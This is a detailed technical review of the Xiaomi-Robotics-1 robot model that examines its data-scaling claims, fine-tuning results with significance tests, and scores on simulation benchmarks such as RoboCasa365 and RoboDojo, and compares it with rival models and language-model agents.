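From 2,500 to 20,000 hours of data, the published success rate rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points per doubling. A straight line with that slope gives 68% at 10,000 hours, close to the measured 69%, and about 92% at 100,000. It would pass 100% at a little over 200,000 hours, so the gains have to shrink before then. This forecast is rough and could easily be ten points off, because there are few measurements and the number of trials is unknown.

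### What other teams have fitted

In November 2025, Generalist fitted a power law relating GEN-0's error after post-training on 16 sets of tasks to the number of recordings used in pre-training. For handling clothes, it used the curve to estimate the error after pre-training on a billion recordings. This is closer to what Kaplan and colleagues did, although Generalist doesn't report checking such a forecast against a larger run.

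Most of the later studies fit a straight line to the logarithm of the hours, so each doubling lowers the error by a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage. Zheng and colleagues give

$$L = 0.024 - 0.003\,\ln(D)$$

with $D$ in hours. They report an $R^2$ of 0.9983, which means that the line accounts for almost all the variation among their five points. But the formula as printed can't be right. It reaches zero at about 3,000 hours and is negative at 20,000, which is impossible for a squared error, and rounding the constants doesn't explain it. It would make sense if $D$ were in thousands of hours or the logarithm were to base ten. The close fit may well be genuine, but nobody should use the printed equation for forecasts.

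*Motus2* (2026) reports a similar straight-line relation from 2,000 to 20,000 hours, almost the same range as Xiaomi's, using video from paired cameras. According to Ma and colleagues, *HumanScale* (2026) also found a straight-line relation for errors on recordings of real robots. Over a tenfold range, a straight line and a gentle power law are hard to tell apart. Beyond that range they diverge, because the line eventually reaches zero and the power law never does.

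Ma and colleagues fitted success rates instead of errors. They pre-trained models on up to 50,000 hours of first-person video, post-trained them on 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, and ran 2,500 trials in each test setting. In their first series, from 100 to 10,000 hours, each tenfold increase in video raised the success rate by about 4 percentage points in familiar scenes, 16 in scenes with new backgrounds and table surfaces, and 10 when clutter, lighting and table height changed as well.

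Their second series used a different model design and went up to 50,000 hours. In scenes with new backgrounds, success rose from 49.1% with 100 hours to 62.4% with 5,000. A straight line through those two points, with hours on a logarithmic scale, predicts 70.2% at 50,000 hours, and the measured rate was 73.2%. In the hardest setting, the same method predicts 38.5%, and the measured rate was 42.9%. Success therefore kept rising over the last tenfold increase in data, slightly faster than predicted. This is better evidence than Xiaomi's that training on more than 20,000 hours is worthwhile, although it comes from simulation and a different kind of recording.

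Dyna Robotics used even more data, over a million hours of first-person video, and advertises its DYNA-2 model as the "first true scaling law in robotics". In *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, topicqueue reports that the average score on 14 tasks after robot post-training was 20% with 1,000 hours of video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million. The average rose fairly smoothly, but on one task, turning a key in a lockbox, the robot scored 0% up to 100,000 hours and 90% with a million. A curve fitted to the averages may therefore be a poor guide to how much data a robot needs to learn a particular task.

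The number of hours also doesn't measure variety. Ma and colleagues built two series of datasets from the same 5,000-hour collection. In one, the smaller sets covered fewer tasks and scenes, so the 100-hour set had only 62 tasks. In the other, every set kept the full range of 2,288 tasks. Success rose more steeply with hours in the first series. In scenes with new backgrounds, the difference was nearly 5 points per tenfold increase in hours. Both series end with the same 5,000 hours, so the steeper rise mostly reflects lower success with the smaller, narrower datasets. Guo and colleagues don't say how they chose their 12.5% subset. If they drew episodes at random, even the smallest set probably covered most kinds of place, and their curves mainly measure the effect of more hours in similar places.

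In *RDT2*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used more than 10,000 hours of UMI recordings from over 100 homes, the kind of data most like Xiaomi's. They trained models of four sizes and report consistent, predictable gains when the data and the model grow together.

### Whether more data beats a bigger model

Over the ranges Xiaomi tested, the error curves for Xiaomi-Robotics-1 support The Decoder's headline that more data beats bigger models. But those ranges were unequal, since Xiaomi increased the data eightfold and the model size only fourfold.

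The robot test results look different when expressed per doubling. Three doublings of the data, from 2,500 to 20,000 hours, added 22 points, or about 7 per doubling. Two doublings of the model, from 2.6 to 10.5 billion parameters, added 18 points, or 9 per doubling. Most of the gain from model size came between the 2B and 5B versions. The step to 10B added only 4 points, compared with 6 for the last doubling of the data. These differences are too small to show that either kind of growth is better. Guo and colleagues call data and model size complementary.

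The Decoder also writes that more data helped much more than more compute. Xiaomi's experiment can't show this without figures for how much computation each run used. A larger model needs more computation for each example, but training for longer on more recordings also requires more.

The balance may also shift as the dataset grows. Hoffmann and colleagues split a language model's error into three parts:

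$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the amount of data. $E$ is the error that would remain if both were unlimited, and the other constants are fitted. A larger model reduces only the second term, and more data reduces only the third.

Suppose that for the 5B version at 20,000 hours, the size part of the error is 2, the data part is 8, and both exponents are 0.5. (These values are invented, since nobody has fitted this formula to Xiaomi's model.) Doubling the data would then lower the error by 2.3 and doubling the model would lower it by 0.6, so data would help about four times as much. At 100,000 hours, the data part would be down to 3.6. Doubling the data would then lower the error by 1.05, while doubling the model would still lower it by 0.6. At 320,000 hours, doubling either one would help equally. A test of three model sizes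 on a fixed 20,000 hours would give the same results in all of these cases, and it can't show which size is best for 100,000 hours.

Generalist's GEN-0 results give a practical reason to expect such a shift. Models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early in pre-training, which Generalist calls ossification, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. The 5B version of Xiaomi-Robotics-1 could likewise be large enough for 20,000 hours but too small for the full corpus. To find out, Xiaomi would need to train each size on several amounts of data, including 100,000 hours.

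Evidence from late 2026 is mixed. In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept their robot data fixed and increased first-person video from 1% to 100% of about 1,850 hours. Their VLAs used the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL, the same model family that Xiaomi uses. More video reduced the error in predicted wrist position by about the same amount for both sizes. That fits Guo and colleagues' suggestion that a few billion parameters are enough for a small dataset.

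Yuan and colleagues also found that the errors for wrist rotation and fingertips did not fall consistently. They suspect that inaccurate hand tracking hides small movements. A handheld gripper records rotation more directly, so Xiaomi's data may not have this problem. But Guo and colleagues publish only a combined error, so readers can't tell which movements improved.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*, found that much larger VLMs improved robot performance. They connected VLMs of 2 billion to 552 billion parameters to the same kind of action network and trained only the action side, using the same robot data each time. On a real robot, the largest model plugged in a charger in 9 of 10 trials, compared with 4 of 10 for a 2B model. On LIBERO's simulated tasks, average success rose from about 91% for the 2B models to 94% for the better of the two 32B models and 96.1% for the largest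 model.

The improvement may not come from size itself, because a larger VLM also has more knowledge from the web, and the 552B model comes from a different developer than the others. *ScaleVLA* still shows that a better VLM can help when robot data stays the same. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without a very large model. Additional training on public robot data prepared a VLM for robot control and improved later results on a fixed amount of data for each task.

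### Generalisation or recall

A robot that tidies an unfamiliar sofa may have learned how cushions and furniture behave in general, or it may be repeating a movement from a recording of a very similar sofa. The success rate is the same in both cases, but a robot that repeats a recorded movement is more likely to fail in an unusual home.

This question came up in April 2026 over π0.7. The Decoder reports that Physical Intelligence drew criticism for saying the model could generalise when it may have been recalling similar training data. It adds that Xiaomi's emphasis on more data makes the question harder to settle. A larger collection is more likely to contain something close to any given test, and eleven years of recordings are too much for anyone to check by watching.

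The rooms and objects in Xiaomi's robot test were new, which rules out the simplest form of recall. But the post-training data included all four tasks, so the test doesn't show whether the model can do new kinds of task. Liu and colleagues set a harder test for RDT2, in which the robot, object, room and instruction were all unfamiliar.

The handheld recordings need the same scrutiny. All of Xiaomi's models had the same post-training, so the rise from 26% to 75% came from pre-training. The pre-training recordings may well have included people putting away shoes and arranging cushions, since they came from so many homes. The gain could come from general skill with a gripper or from many examples that closely resemble the four tasks. Guo and colleagues do not report searching for similar recordings. Generalist has built a tool that could help, which finds recordings by description and shows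 their nearest neighbours.

Guo and colleagues don't say whether the held-out recordings used to measure error came from different homes than the training recordings. If the same kitchen appears in both sets, the error could be low partly because the model was trained on recordings from that kitchen.

Changing a familiar test can show whether a model relies on recall. Yu and colleagues ran models trained on LIBERO, without retraining, on LIBERO-PRO, which alters the objects and surroundings. The largest model averaged 96.1% on the original tasks and 45.1% on the altered ones. One of the 2B models fell from 90.7% to 23.3%. The altered tests cover only some of the original tasks, so the averages aren't exactly comparable, but drops this large suggest that high scores on LIBERO depend heavily on familiar scenes. The larger model's score fell less, which is another reason not to dismiss model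 size.

Ma and colleagues provide some evidence that pre-training on people's movements improves generalisation. In their second series, as the pre-training video increased from 100 to 50,000 hours, success stayed at 87% to 89% in plain simulated scenes but rose from 21.5% to 42.9% in the hardest altered ones. Recall of the altered scenes can't explain the increase, because the videos came from the real world and the robot demonstrations showed only plain simulated scenes.

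Xiaomi could test this more directly on its own model by removing every recording of shoes from pre-training and repeating the shoe task. If success stayed near 75%, the model would have learned the skill from other activities. If it fell back towards zero, most of the benefit would have come from recordings of people handling shoes.

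## Learning new tasks from a few hours of demonstrations

Xiaomi's post-training data already included shoe storage and sofa tidying. To measure how quickly Xiaomi-Robotics-1 learns new tasks, the company's researchers fine-tuned the finished model on robot demonstrations of four tasks that were absent from Xiaomi's own robot recordings.

| Task | What the robot has to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
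| Phone packing | Put a phone and an instruction manual in a box and close the lid | Coordinating two arms |
| Printer refilling | Pick up a stack of paper, pass it from one gripper to the other and push it into the tray | Paper bends |
| Laundry loading | Open a washing machine, bring the basket to it, put the clothes in, take the basket away and close the door | Many steps, and the robot has to drive |
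| Box packing | Put five named objects in a box | Matching names to objects |

The tasks may be new to the model only in the sense that it had not seen a robot do them. The handheld recordings may well show people packing boxes or loading washing machines, and Xiaomi does not say that it removed these tasks.

The full set of demonstrations totaled 144 hours. For a low-data setting, the researchers kept a quarter of the recordings of each task, or 36 hours. This averaged nine hours per task, but printer refilling had 10.3, so The Decoder's figure of less than ten hours for each task is true only of the average.

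Nine hours contain about 270 demonstrations if each takes two minutes. Xiaomi previously used much more data. It recorded hundreds of hours each of Lego and towels, and used 20 hours to teach its previous model to put earbuds into their charging cases, according to the project page for *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*. Other teams have used less. Generalist needed about an hour of robot data per task for GEN-1, and *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) describes robot tests with 40 to 200 demonstrations per task.

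### Moving without waiting for the next chunk

For fine-tuning, Xiaomi reused asynchronous execution, a method from its previous model, Xiaomi-Robotics-0. The simpler alternative is synchronous execution, in which the robot carries out part of an action chunk, stops, and waits for the next one. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 needed 80 milliseconds to generate each chunk. A robot that carries out 20 steps at 30 steps per second would move for 667 milliseconds and then stand still for 80, so it would be idle 11% of the time.

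In asynchronous execution, the robot keeps moving while the software computes the next chunk. Suppose a chunk has 30 steps, numbered from 0, and the software starts computing the next one when the robot reaches step 20. The computation takes 80 milliseconds, in which the robot gets through 2.4 steps, so the new chunk is ready before step 23. Because the new chunk starts from step 20, when the cameras took their pictures, its first three steps are already out of date. The software skips them and continues from the fourth.

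The two chunks have to fit together at that point. Each chunk starts from different random noise, so the old one might take the gripper to the left of an obstacle and the new one to the right. Switching between them would then jerk the arm, perhaps into a position unlike anything in the training data. To prevent this, the DiT receives the steps that the robot will carry out during the calculation, here steps 20 to 22, as a starting point. Cai and colleagues call these steps an action prefix in *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*. The prefix can be up to six steps long, which covers delays of up to 200 milliseconds. This leaves some room for Xiaomi-Robotics-1, which is probably slower.

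With a prefix, the DiT can learn to continue the last movement instead of responding to new images. Cai and colleagues observed this in a version of their model without countermeasures. When the robot picked up several layers of a towel by mistake, flinging the towel did not flatten it, but the robot often kept flinging it instead of taking a new grip.

The full version limits which steps can attend to the prefix and shifts the position numbers of the new steps. The limit makes copying harder but not impossible, because some information can still pass from step to step through the DiT's layers. Training also gives more weight to examples in which the predicted movement is far from the recorded one. These are often moments when a person changed direction. According to the project page, training also randomly hides parts of the prefix but always leaves the last few steps visible.

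The full version avoided the repeated flinging. Cai and colleagues attribute its slightly lower success rate in the Lego test to asynchronous execution, which makes robots react more slowly and so grasp less precisely. Xiaomi published success rates for the four new tasks but no speeds, so asynchronous execution may have caused Xiaomi-Robotics-1 to fail a few more attempts, while any gain in speed would not appear in the results.

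### Results

The researchers compared Xiaomi-Robotics-1 with Xiaomi-Robotics-0, which they fine-tuned with the same asynchronous method, and with π0.5, the older model from Physical Intelligence. For π0.5 they followed Physical Intelligence's public fine-tuning instructions. Each model had ten trials per task in each setting. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* gives these success rates:

| Task | Xiaomi-Robotics-1, 36 hours | π0.5, 36 hours | Xiaomi-Robotics-1, 144 hours | π0.5, 144 hours |
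|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone packing | 70% | 30% | 80% | 40% |
| Printer refilling | 70% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Laundry loading | 80% | 40% | 100% | 50% |
| Box packing | 80% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 75% | 40% | 85% | 53% |

Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had a lower average than its successor in both settings. With the smaller dataset, it never completed laundry loading and succeeded in at most 20% of the printer trials. With the larger one, all three models packed the box correctly every time. Box packing was the easiest task for all three, and the one on which Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and π0.5 differed least.

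A trial counts as a success only if the robot completes every step. A robot that gets each of five steps right 95% of the time would therefore succeed in only 77% of trials. To give credit for partial completion, the researchers also calculated a progress score from milestones. For phone packing, the milestones are:

| Milestone | Share of the progress score |
|---|---|
| Grasp the phone | 10% |
| Place the phone in the box | 10% |
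| Grasp the manual | 30% |
| Place the manual in the box | 10% |
| Grasp the lid | 10% |
| Close the lid | 30% |

A robot that does everything except close the lid scores 70%. The manual probably counts for more than the phone because a thin booklet is harder to pick up. In laundry loading and box packing, each of the five milestones is worth 20%.

In the low-data setting, average progress was 90% for Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and 66% for π0.5. We can use these averages to calculate how far the robots got when they failed. For Xiaomi-Robotics-1, 40 trials at 90% equal the progress of 36 complete trials. Its 30 successes account for 30 of those, leaving 6 for the ten failures, an average of 60% progress. By the same calculation, π0.5 averaged about 43% in its 24 failed trials.

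The difference is clearest on the washing machine task. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded in 8 of 10 trials and scored 96% for progress, so each failed trial must have missed exactly one milestone. π0.5 often had trouble opening the door, which the robot has to do before it can put the clothes in.

### What ten trials can show

With so few trials, luck has a large effect on the percentages. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true success rate. For a measured rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials, it is

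$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $z = 1.96$, the range contains the true rate about 95% of the time. For 30 successes in 40 trials, the formula gives 0.728 ± 0.130, or 60% to 86%.

The last column of the next table comes from Fisher's exact test. It gives the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the two models were equally good.

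| Comparison | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | π0.5 | Probability by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, 36 hours | 30 of 40 (60–86%) | 16 of 40 (26–55%) | 0.3% |
| All tasks, 144 hours | 34 of 40 (71–93%) | 21 of 40 (37–67%) | 0.3% |
| Phone packing, 36 hours | 7 of 10 (40–89%) | 3 of 10 (11–60%) | 18% |
| Printer refilling, 36 hours | 7 of 10 (40–89%) | 2 of 10 (6–51%) | 7% |
| Laundry loading, 144 hours | 10 of 10 (72–100%) | 5 of 10 (24–76%) | 3% |

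The overall advantage is very unlikely to be due to luck in either setting, but the results for individual tasks are much less certain. Of the eight single-task comparisons between the two models, only laundry loading with 144 hours is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Xiaomi-Robotics-1's success rate at refilling a printer fell from 70% to 60% when it had four times as much demonstration data, but this is a difference of one trial out of ten. Even if the extra demonstrations had raised the true success rate from 70% to 80%, testing each version ten times would show a drop about one time in five. The average success rate rose from 75% to 85%, but this is a difference of only four trials out of 40, so it could also be due to chance.

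Xiaomi describes its model as more data-efficient. The best evidence for this is that Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded 30 times with 36 hours of demonstrations, while π0.5 succeeded 21 times with 144 hours. If both were equally likely to succeed, a gap this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

These calculations account only for chance variation between trials, not for differences between training runs. *X-World* (2026) notes the same limit in its own comparison of robot models, and Xiaomi reports no repeated training runs. Four tasks are also a small sample of what people might want a robot to learn. *Any2Act* (2026), which gives Wilson intervals for its results, used 600 trials in each of two tests.

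### Experience with Xiaomi's robots

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 probably had an advantage before fine-tuning began, because its post-training data came mostly from Xiaomi's own mobile and two-armed robots. The researchers don't name the robots used for the four tasks, but the tasks call for machines of these kinds. If they were the same machines, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had already trained on thousands of hours of data from their arms and cameras and only had to learn the tasks, while π0.5 had to learn the robots as well from the same nine hours of demonstrations per task.

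π0.5 was not short of robot data in general. *openpi (pi0.6 Custom Version)*, a modified copy of Physical Intelligence's code, describes the base models as pre-trained on more than 10,000 hours of it. But the same description warns that Physical Intelligence developed π0, the predecessor of π0.5, for its own robots.

The results for Xiaomi-Robotics-0 fit this explanation. Xiaomi's own recordings for that model showed two-armed robots handling Lego and towels, so it wasn't trained to drive Xiaomi's mobile robots. It failed at laundry loading, which requires driving. But it also lacked the handheld recordings, so its failure doesn't show which kind of missing data caused it.

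*AIRoA MoMa* (2026) suggests that the advantage may be small on easy tasks. Its researchers fine-tuned π0.5 for a mobile robot, both directly and after further pre-training on mobile-robot data. The model succeeded in 35 of 42 trials (83%) without the extra pre-training and 60 of 70 (86%) with it. They warn that this was not a controlled comparison, because the amount of fine-tuning differed. They also tested short steps such as picking up a bottle, on which π0.5 had little room to improve.

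Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RobotAgentBench*, ran a more neutral test, on a robot that neither company makes. They fine-tuned eleven models for a simulated AgiBot G1, a two-armed robot on wheels, and tested them on household tasks. On 26 tasks with explicit instructions, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest progress score, 18.1 out of 100, compared with 13.1 for π0.5. This supports Xiaomi's claim that its model is a good starting point for new tasks, although the amount of training differed between models.

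The other results were less favourable to Xiaomi-Robotics-1. When a trial began just after a mistake, such as a missed grasp, it scored 5.8 and π0.5 scored 20.3. When someone moved an object or changed the lighting during the task, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 scored 21.6 and π0.5 scored 8.1. Across all five kinds of test, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and π0.5 had almost equal averages, at 12.4 and 11.9 respectively.

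Xiaomi could have separated the effect of the handheld recordings from that of its robot data. For the out-of-the-box test, the researchers had already built a version with the same post-training but no handheld pre-training. Fine-tuning that version on the same 36 hours would have shown how much the handheld recordings helped. They could also have trained π0.5 on Xiaomi's robot data before fine-tuning it.

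### Whether π0.5 was the strongest rival

π0.5 was a reasonable choice of rival, since many teams were using it. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) reports that the top two entries in the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, a competition in simulated housework, were built on π0.5, and that it was still a common base for fine-tuning in November 2026.

π0.5 was probably not the strongest open model in every test. *LM-X* (August 2026) compared models on seven real-robot tasks, using the same demonstrations for each model. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 50.7% of trials and π0.5 in 36.4%. In *X-World*, X-VLA succeeded in 70 of 120 trials and π0.5 in 54. Xiaomi's researchers list X-VLA and an earlier version of GR00T in their simulation results, so they knew of both.

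π0.5 did well in other tests. It was the best of the existing models in *Achieve What You Imagined*, with 61.4% on four real-robot tasks. Mao and colleagues found that it beat X-VLA on average (11.9 against 5.9), but InternVLA-A1.5 came first with 18.0, ahead of π0.5 and Xiaomi-Robotics-1.

The ranking depends on the robot and the tasks, so we don't know which open model would have done best on Xiaomi's four tasks. If one had beaten π0.5 by 14 points, as GR00T did in *LM-X*, it would have succeeded in about 22 of the 40 low-data trials. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 would still have led with 30 successes, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

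## Results on four simulation benchmarks

Ten trials per task on a real robot can distinguish models only if their performance differs greatly. In simulation, software calculates how the robot and the objects move and draws the camera images, so researchers can run thousands of trials under the same conditions. In *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, Guo and colleagues report the best overall result on four simulation benchmarks.

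The researchers trained the model on each benchmark's own demonstrations before testing it on that benchmark. The results therefore show how well it learns from a fixed set of examples, but they are little evidence of how well it works without that training.

| Benchmark | Simulated robot | Training data | Trials | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | One arm, 24 kitchen tasks | 300 computer-generated demonstrations, presumably for each task | 2,400 | 74.5% | 72.6% (World2Act) |
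| RoboCasa365 | One arm on a wheeled base, 50 kitchen tasks | 100 demonstrations per training task | Not given | 57.4% | 46.6% (ABot-M0.6) |
| VLABench | Ten tasks, each under five conditions | 500 demonstrations per task | 2,500 | 59.1% | 53.2% (ERVLA) |
| RoboDojo | Two arms at a table, 42 tasks | 3,500 demonstrations (20.7 hours) | 2,100 per training run | 20.07 points, 13.93% success | 13.07 points, 8.80% success (Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA) |

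Guo and colleagues give no scores for a version without handheld pre-training, so these results don't show how much the 100,000 hours contributed.

### Kitchen tasks

The RoboCasa tasks include moving objects, opening doors and drawers, operating appliances and making coffee. The robot works in five kitchens, two of them in styles that are not in the training data, and handles objects it was not trained on.

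Xiaomi's lead of 1.9 points is about 46 successes in 2,400 trials. If World2Act's developers ran as many trials, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in seven. The set-ups may also differ. GINIGEN-AI's *RoboCasa Kitchen Leaderboard* notes that RoboCasa has no official ranking and that published results follow different protocols.

RoboCasa365 extends the same simulator to 365 tasks, and the standard test uses 50 of them. Eighteen are atomic tasks, which need a single skill. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* gives closing a fridge and turning on a microwave as examples. The other 32 are composite tasks with several steps, such as loading a dishwasher. Half of these 32 appear in the training data.

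| Tasks | Number | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | ABot-M0.6 | Contribution to the overall lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | 18 | 80.2% | 79.4% | 0.3 points |
| Composite, in the training data | 16 | 57.1% | 48.3% | 2.8 points |
| Composite, unseen | 16 | 32.1% | 7.9% | 7.7 points |
| All | 50 | 57.4% | 46.6% | 10.8 points |

The last column shows each difference multiplied by that group's share of the 50 tasks. Unseen composite tasks account for 71% of the lead and atomic tasks for 3%. Xiaomi's model more than doubled the best earlier score on the unseen tasks, which was 14.9%, by Qwen-RobotManip.

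The two leading models are almost equal on atomic tasks, so more reliable single skills can't explain this gain. A robot that completes each skill 80% of the time would complete two in a row 64% of the time and five in a row 33% of the time. This calculation is approximate, because tasks differ in length and a mistake in one step can make the next one harder, but Xiaomi's composite scores are roughly in that range. ABot-M0.6 does nearly as well on composite tasks from its training data but very badly on new ones, which suggests that it learned particular sequences and can't easily combine the same skills in another order.

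The test kitchens were closer to the training data than the tasks were. According to the *Auriga Technical Report* (2026), entries on the official leaderboard, including Xiaomi's, run in kitchens from the pre-training set rather than in the separate target kitchens that some papers use.

The introduction to the first version of Xiaomi's paper gives the overall result as 57.6%, while the abstract and the results table give 57.4%. The scores for the three groups of tasks average 57.4%, so 57.6% is probably a mistake.

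In *Body and Soul*, an outside team (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) got nearly the same result. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded in 57.5% of 200 RoboCasa365 scenes, so its true success rate is plausibly between 51% and 64%.

In 193 failures from an earlier run, the robot went for the wrong target in an estimated 24% and lost track of the steps in another 19%. In one trial, it was told to turn on the rear-left burner but turned the front-left knob. In another, it was told to put two pieces of broccoli in a pot and then stir, but it began stirring with one piece still on the counter. About 53% of the failures were physical, such as a missed grasp.

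Shen and colleagues then had GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, supervise the robot. Astra checked the camera images every few seconds, reworded the instruction when the robot went wrong, and occasionally moved the arm itself. Success rose to 70.5% with no further training of Xiaomi's model. The supervised robot succeeded in 37 of the 85 scenes that had failed before, but failed in 11 of the 115 that had succeeded. Tasks with several steps accounted for 23 of the net gain of 26 scenes. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 evidently had the motor skills for many of the tasks it failed.

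### Unfamiliar objects and instructions in VLABench

VLABench covers 100 kinds of task, 60 simple and 40 composite, that require skills such as pouring, twisting and hammering, according to the supplement to *VLABench* (2025). The standard test uses ten of them. Guo and colleagues trained their model on ordinary versions of these tasks, then ran 50 trials of each under five conditions, called tracks.

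| Track | What changes from training | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | ERVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Very little | 75.6% | 69.7% |
| Cross-category | New kinds of object | 53.0% | 47.0% |
| Commonsense | The task requires everyday knowledge | 48.4% | 44.0% |
| Instruction | The wording implies the goal without stating it | 55.8% | 58.0% |
| Texture | Surfaces and backgrounds look different | 62.6% | 47.4% |
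| Average | | 59.1% | 53.2% |

The texture track accounts for just over half of Xiaomi's lead. The handheld recordings came from many real places, so pre-training on them may have made the model less dependent on how a scene looks. This is only a guess, because there is no version of the model without this pre-training to compare against.

ERVLA scores 2.2 points higher on the instruction track, though with 500 trials per model that gap could easily be chance. Its average intention score, which measures whether the robot has understood what the person wants, is also slightly higher, at 70.4 against 69.9 for Xiaomi's model. Xiaomi's model has the higher average progress score, 70.3 against 65.9. So the two models interpret instructions about equally well, and Xiaomi's finishes more of the tasks.

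The runner-up, ERVLA, shares six contributors with Xiaomi-Robotics-1, and Guo and colleagues used ERVLA's training method for this benchmark. The method adds written reasoning to the demonstrations, and the model is trained to produce that text for about half of the examples.

### Low scores on RoboDojo

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is much harder. It divides its 42 tasks into five groups to find out which abilities robot models lack. It reports a success rate and a score out of 100 that, like a progress score, gives credit for completed stages. Both overall figures are averages of the five groups' results, so a group with few tasks counts as much as one with many.

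| Group | Example or condition | Xiaomi-Robotics-1: points | Xiaomi-Robotics-1: success | Best other model: success | Human experts: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | New backgrounds and lighting, up to 25 stray objects | 23.55 | 17.00% | 9.33% (Spatial Forcing) | 87.83% |
| Precision | Insert tubes into narrow holes | 26.69 | 18.83% | 12.00% (X-VLA) | 64.00% |
| Long-Horizon | Sort several objects into their places | 38.39 | 23.67% | 14.92% (Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA) | 74.25% |
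| Memory | Pick the object that matches one no longer in view | 7.81 | 6.56% | 12.11% (Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA) | 74.33% |
| Open | Use familiar skills for an instruction absent from training | 3.94 | 3.58% | 1.67% (π0.5) | 79.75% |
| Average | | 20.07 | 13.93% | 8.80% (Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA) | 76.03% |

The percentages for Xiaomi's model are consistent with the official protocol, which requires three training runs, each tested in 2,100 trials. For example, the 3.58% success rate on the Open tasks matches 43 successes in 1,200 trials.

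Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded in 13.93% of trials, compared with 8.80% for the runner-up, the previous best model. That is a 58% higher success rate, but only about five more successes per 100 trials, and the model still failed 86% of the time. Human experts who steered the simulated arms with virtual-reality equipment succeeded in about 76% of trials. This improvement closes about 8% of the gap between the runner-up and the experts.

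Xiaomi's model did poorly on Memory because Guo and colleagues gave it only current images. After an object leaves on a conveyor belt, nothing in the model's input records what it was. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, which has an explicit memory, succeeded almost twice as often. Xiaomi's model still did better on these tasks than the other models in the comparison.

Performance on the Open tasks is a more serious weakness for a model that is supposed to follow new instructions. These tasks need only skills that appear elsewhere in the training data, and people find them fairly easy. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 failed more than 96% of the time, although its success rate was more than double that of π0.5.

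Half of the Generalization trials use the standard scene, and half use random backgrounds, lighting and clutter. Chen and colleagues found that Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA fell from 21.98 points in standard scenes to 1.57 in random ones, while Spatial Forcing fell from 21.25 to 6.98. Guo and colleagues publish only the combined score of 23.55, so it is unclear how well their model performs in the random scenes.

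### Who has passed these scores

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had lost first place on RoboDojo by 4 August 2026, less than three weeks after its announcement. The leaderboard in *XPolicyLab* (2026) shows G0.5, a model from the Galaxea team, narrowly ahead with 20.23 points and 14.88% success.

Later gains were much larger. *HexaShell* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the official results of 30 October, when Q0-Preview led with a success rate of 68.87%, compared with 56.42% for GO-3 Nano Preview and 50.35% for PyRUA-Lean. Q0-Preview and PyRUA-Lean are agents, in which a general-purpose language model processes camera images and controls the robot by calling software tools or writing short programs. In GO-3 Nano Preview, an agent directs a trained robot model.

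Trained robot models have improved as well. DM0.5 scored 19.34% after training on the full set of demonstrations, according to *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026). WALL-OSS-1.0-lite, apparently also a trained model, had scored 34.97% by the end of October.

HexaShell, Gao and colleagues' own agent, uses GPT-6 Astra. Because language models estimate distances poorly, separate software outlines objects and calculates their positions. Without task-specific guidance, the agent succeeded in 69.9% of its RoboDojo trials. It reached 85.0% with about a page of advice for most tasks, which another agent drafted from earlier attempts and a person reviewed. That is higher than the human experts' 76.03%, but Gao and colleagues ran their own trials on public layouts, and the official results of 30 October come from hidden ones.

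The software around the language model matters a great deal, since the same GPT-6 Astra succeeded only 22.5% of the time in an agent built by RoboDojo's developers. The simulator also pauses while HexaShell's language model computes its next move, which wouldn't happen in a real kitchen. The scores therefore don't measure an advantage of Xiaomi-Robotics-1, which controls the arms directly and can respond much faster.

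On RoboCasa365, several entries had passed Xiaomi's 57.4% by early November.

| System | Overall success | Unseen composite tasks | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HexaShell, with task advice | 85.6% | 80.0% | Language model writes code |
| Awomo-0.5I | 64.4% | 45.2% | Probably a world-action model, which also predicts how the scene will change |
| minionx | 62.6% | 43.6% | Not described |
| Awomo-0.5V | 62.5% | 39.4% | Not described |
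| Axiom-0 | 61.6% | 35.8% | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 with added parts and further training |
| Paimon-0 | 58.1% | 36.7% | Not described |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 57.4% | 32.1% | VLA |

HexaShell's figures also come from its own developers. Without task advice, HexaShell scored 59.3% overall, only slightly more than Xiaomi's model. It succeeded less often than Xiaomi's model on atomic tasks (65.6% against 80.2%) but nearly twice as often on unseen composite tasks (61.0% against 32.1%). This fits the failures that Shen and colleagues found. A large language model is better than a trained robot model at working out what to do next, but worse at the movement.

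Combining a robot model with code and skills that improve around it looks promising. *EmbodiedRSI* (2026) reports 77.0% overall and 71.3% on unseen composite tasks for a system that improves the code and skills but leaves the robot model unchanged.

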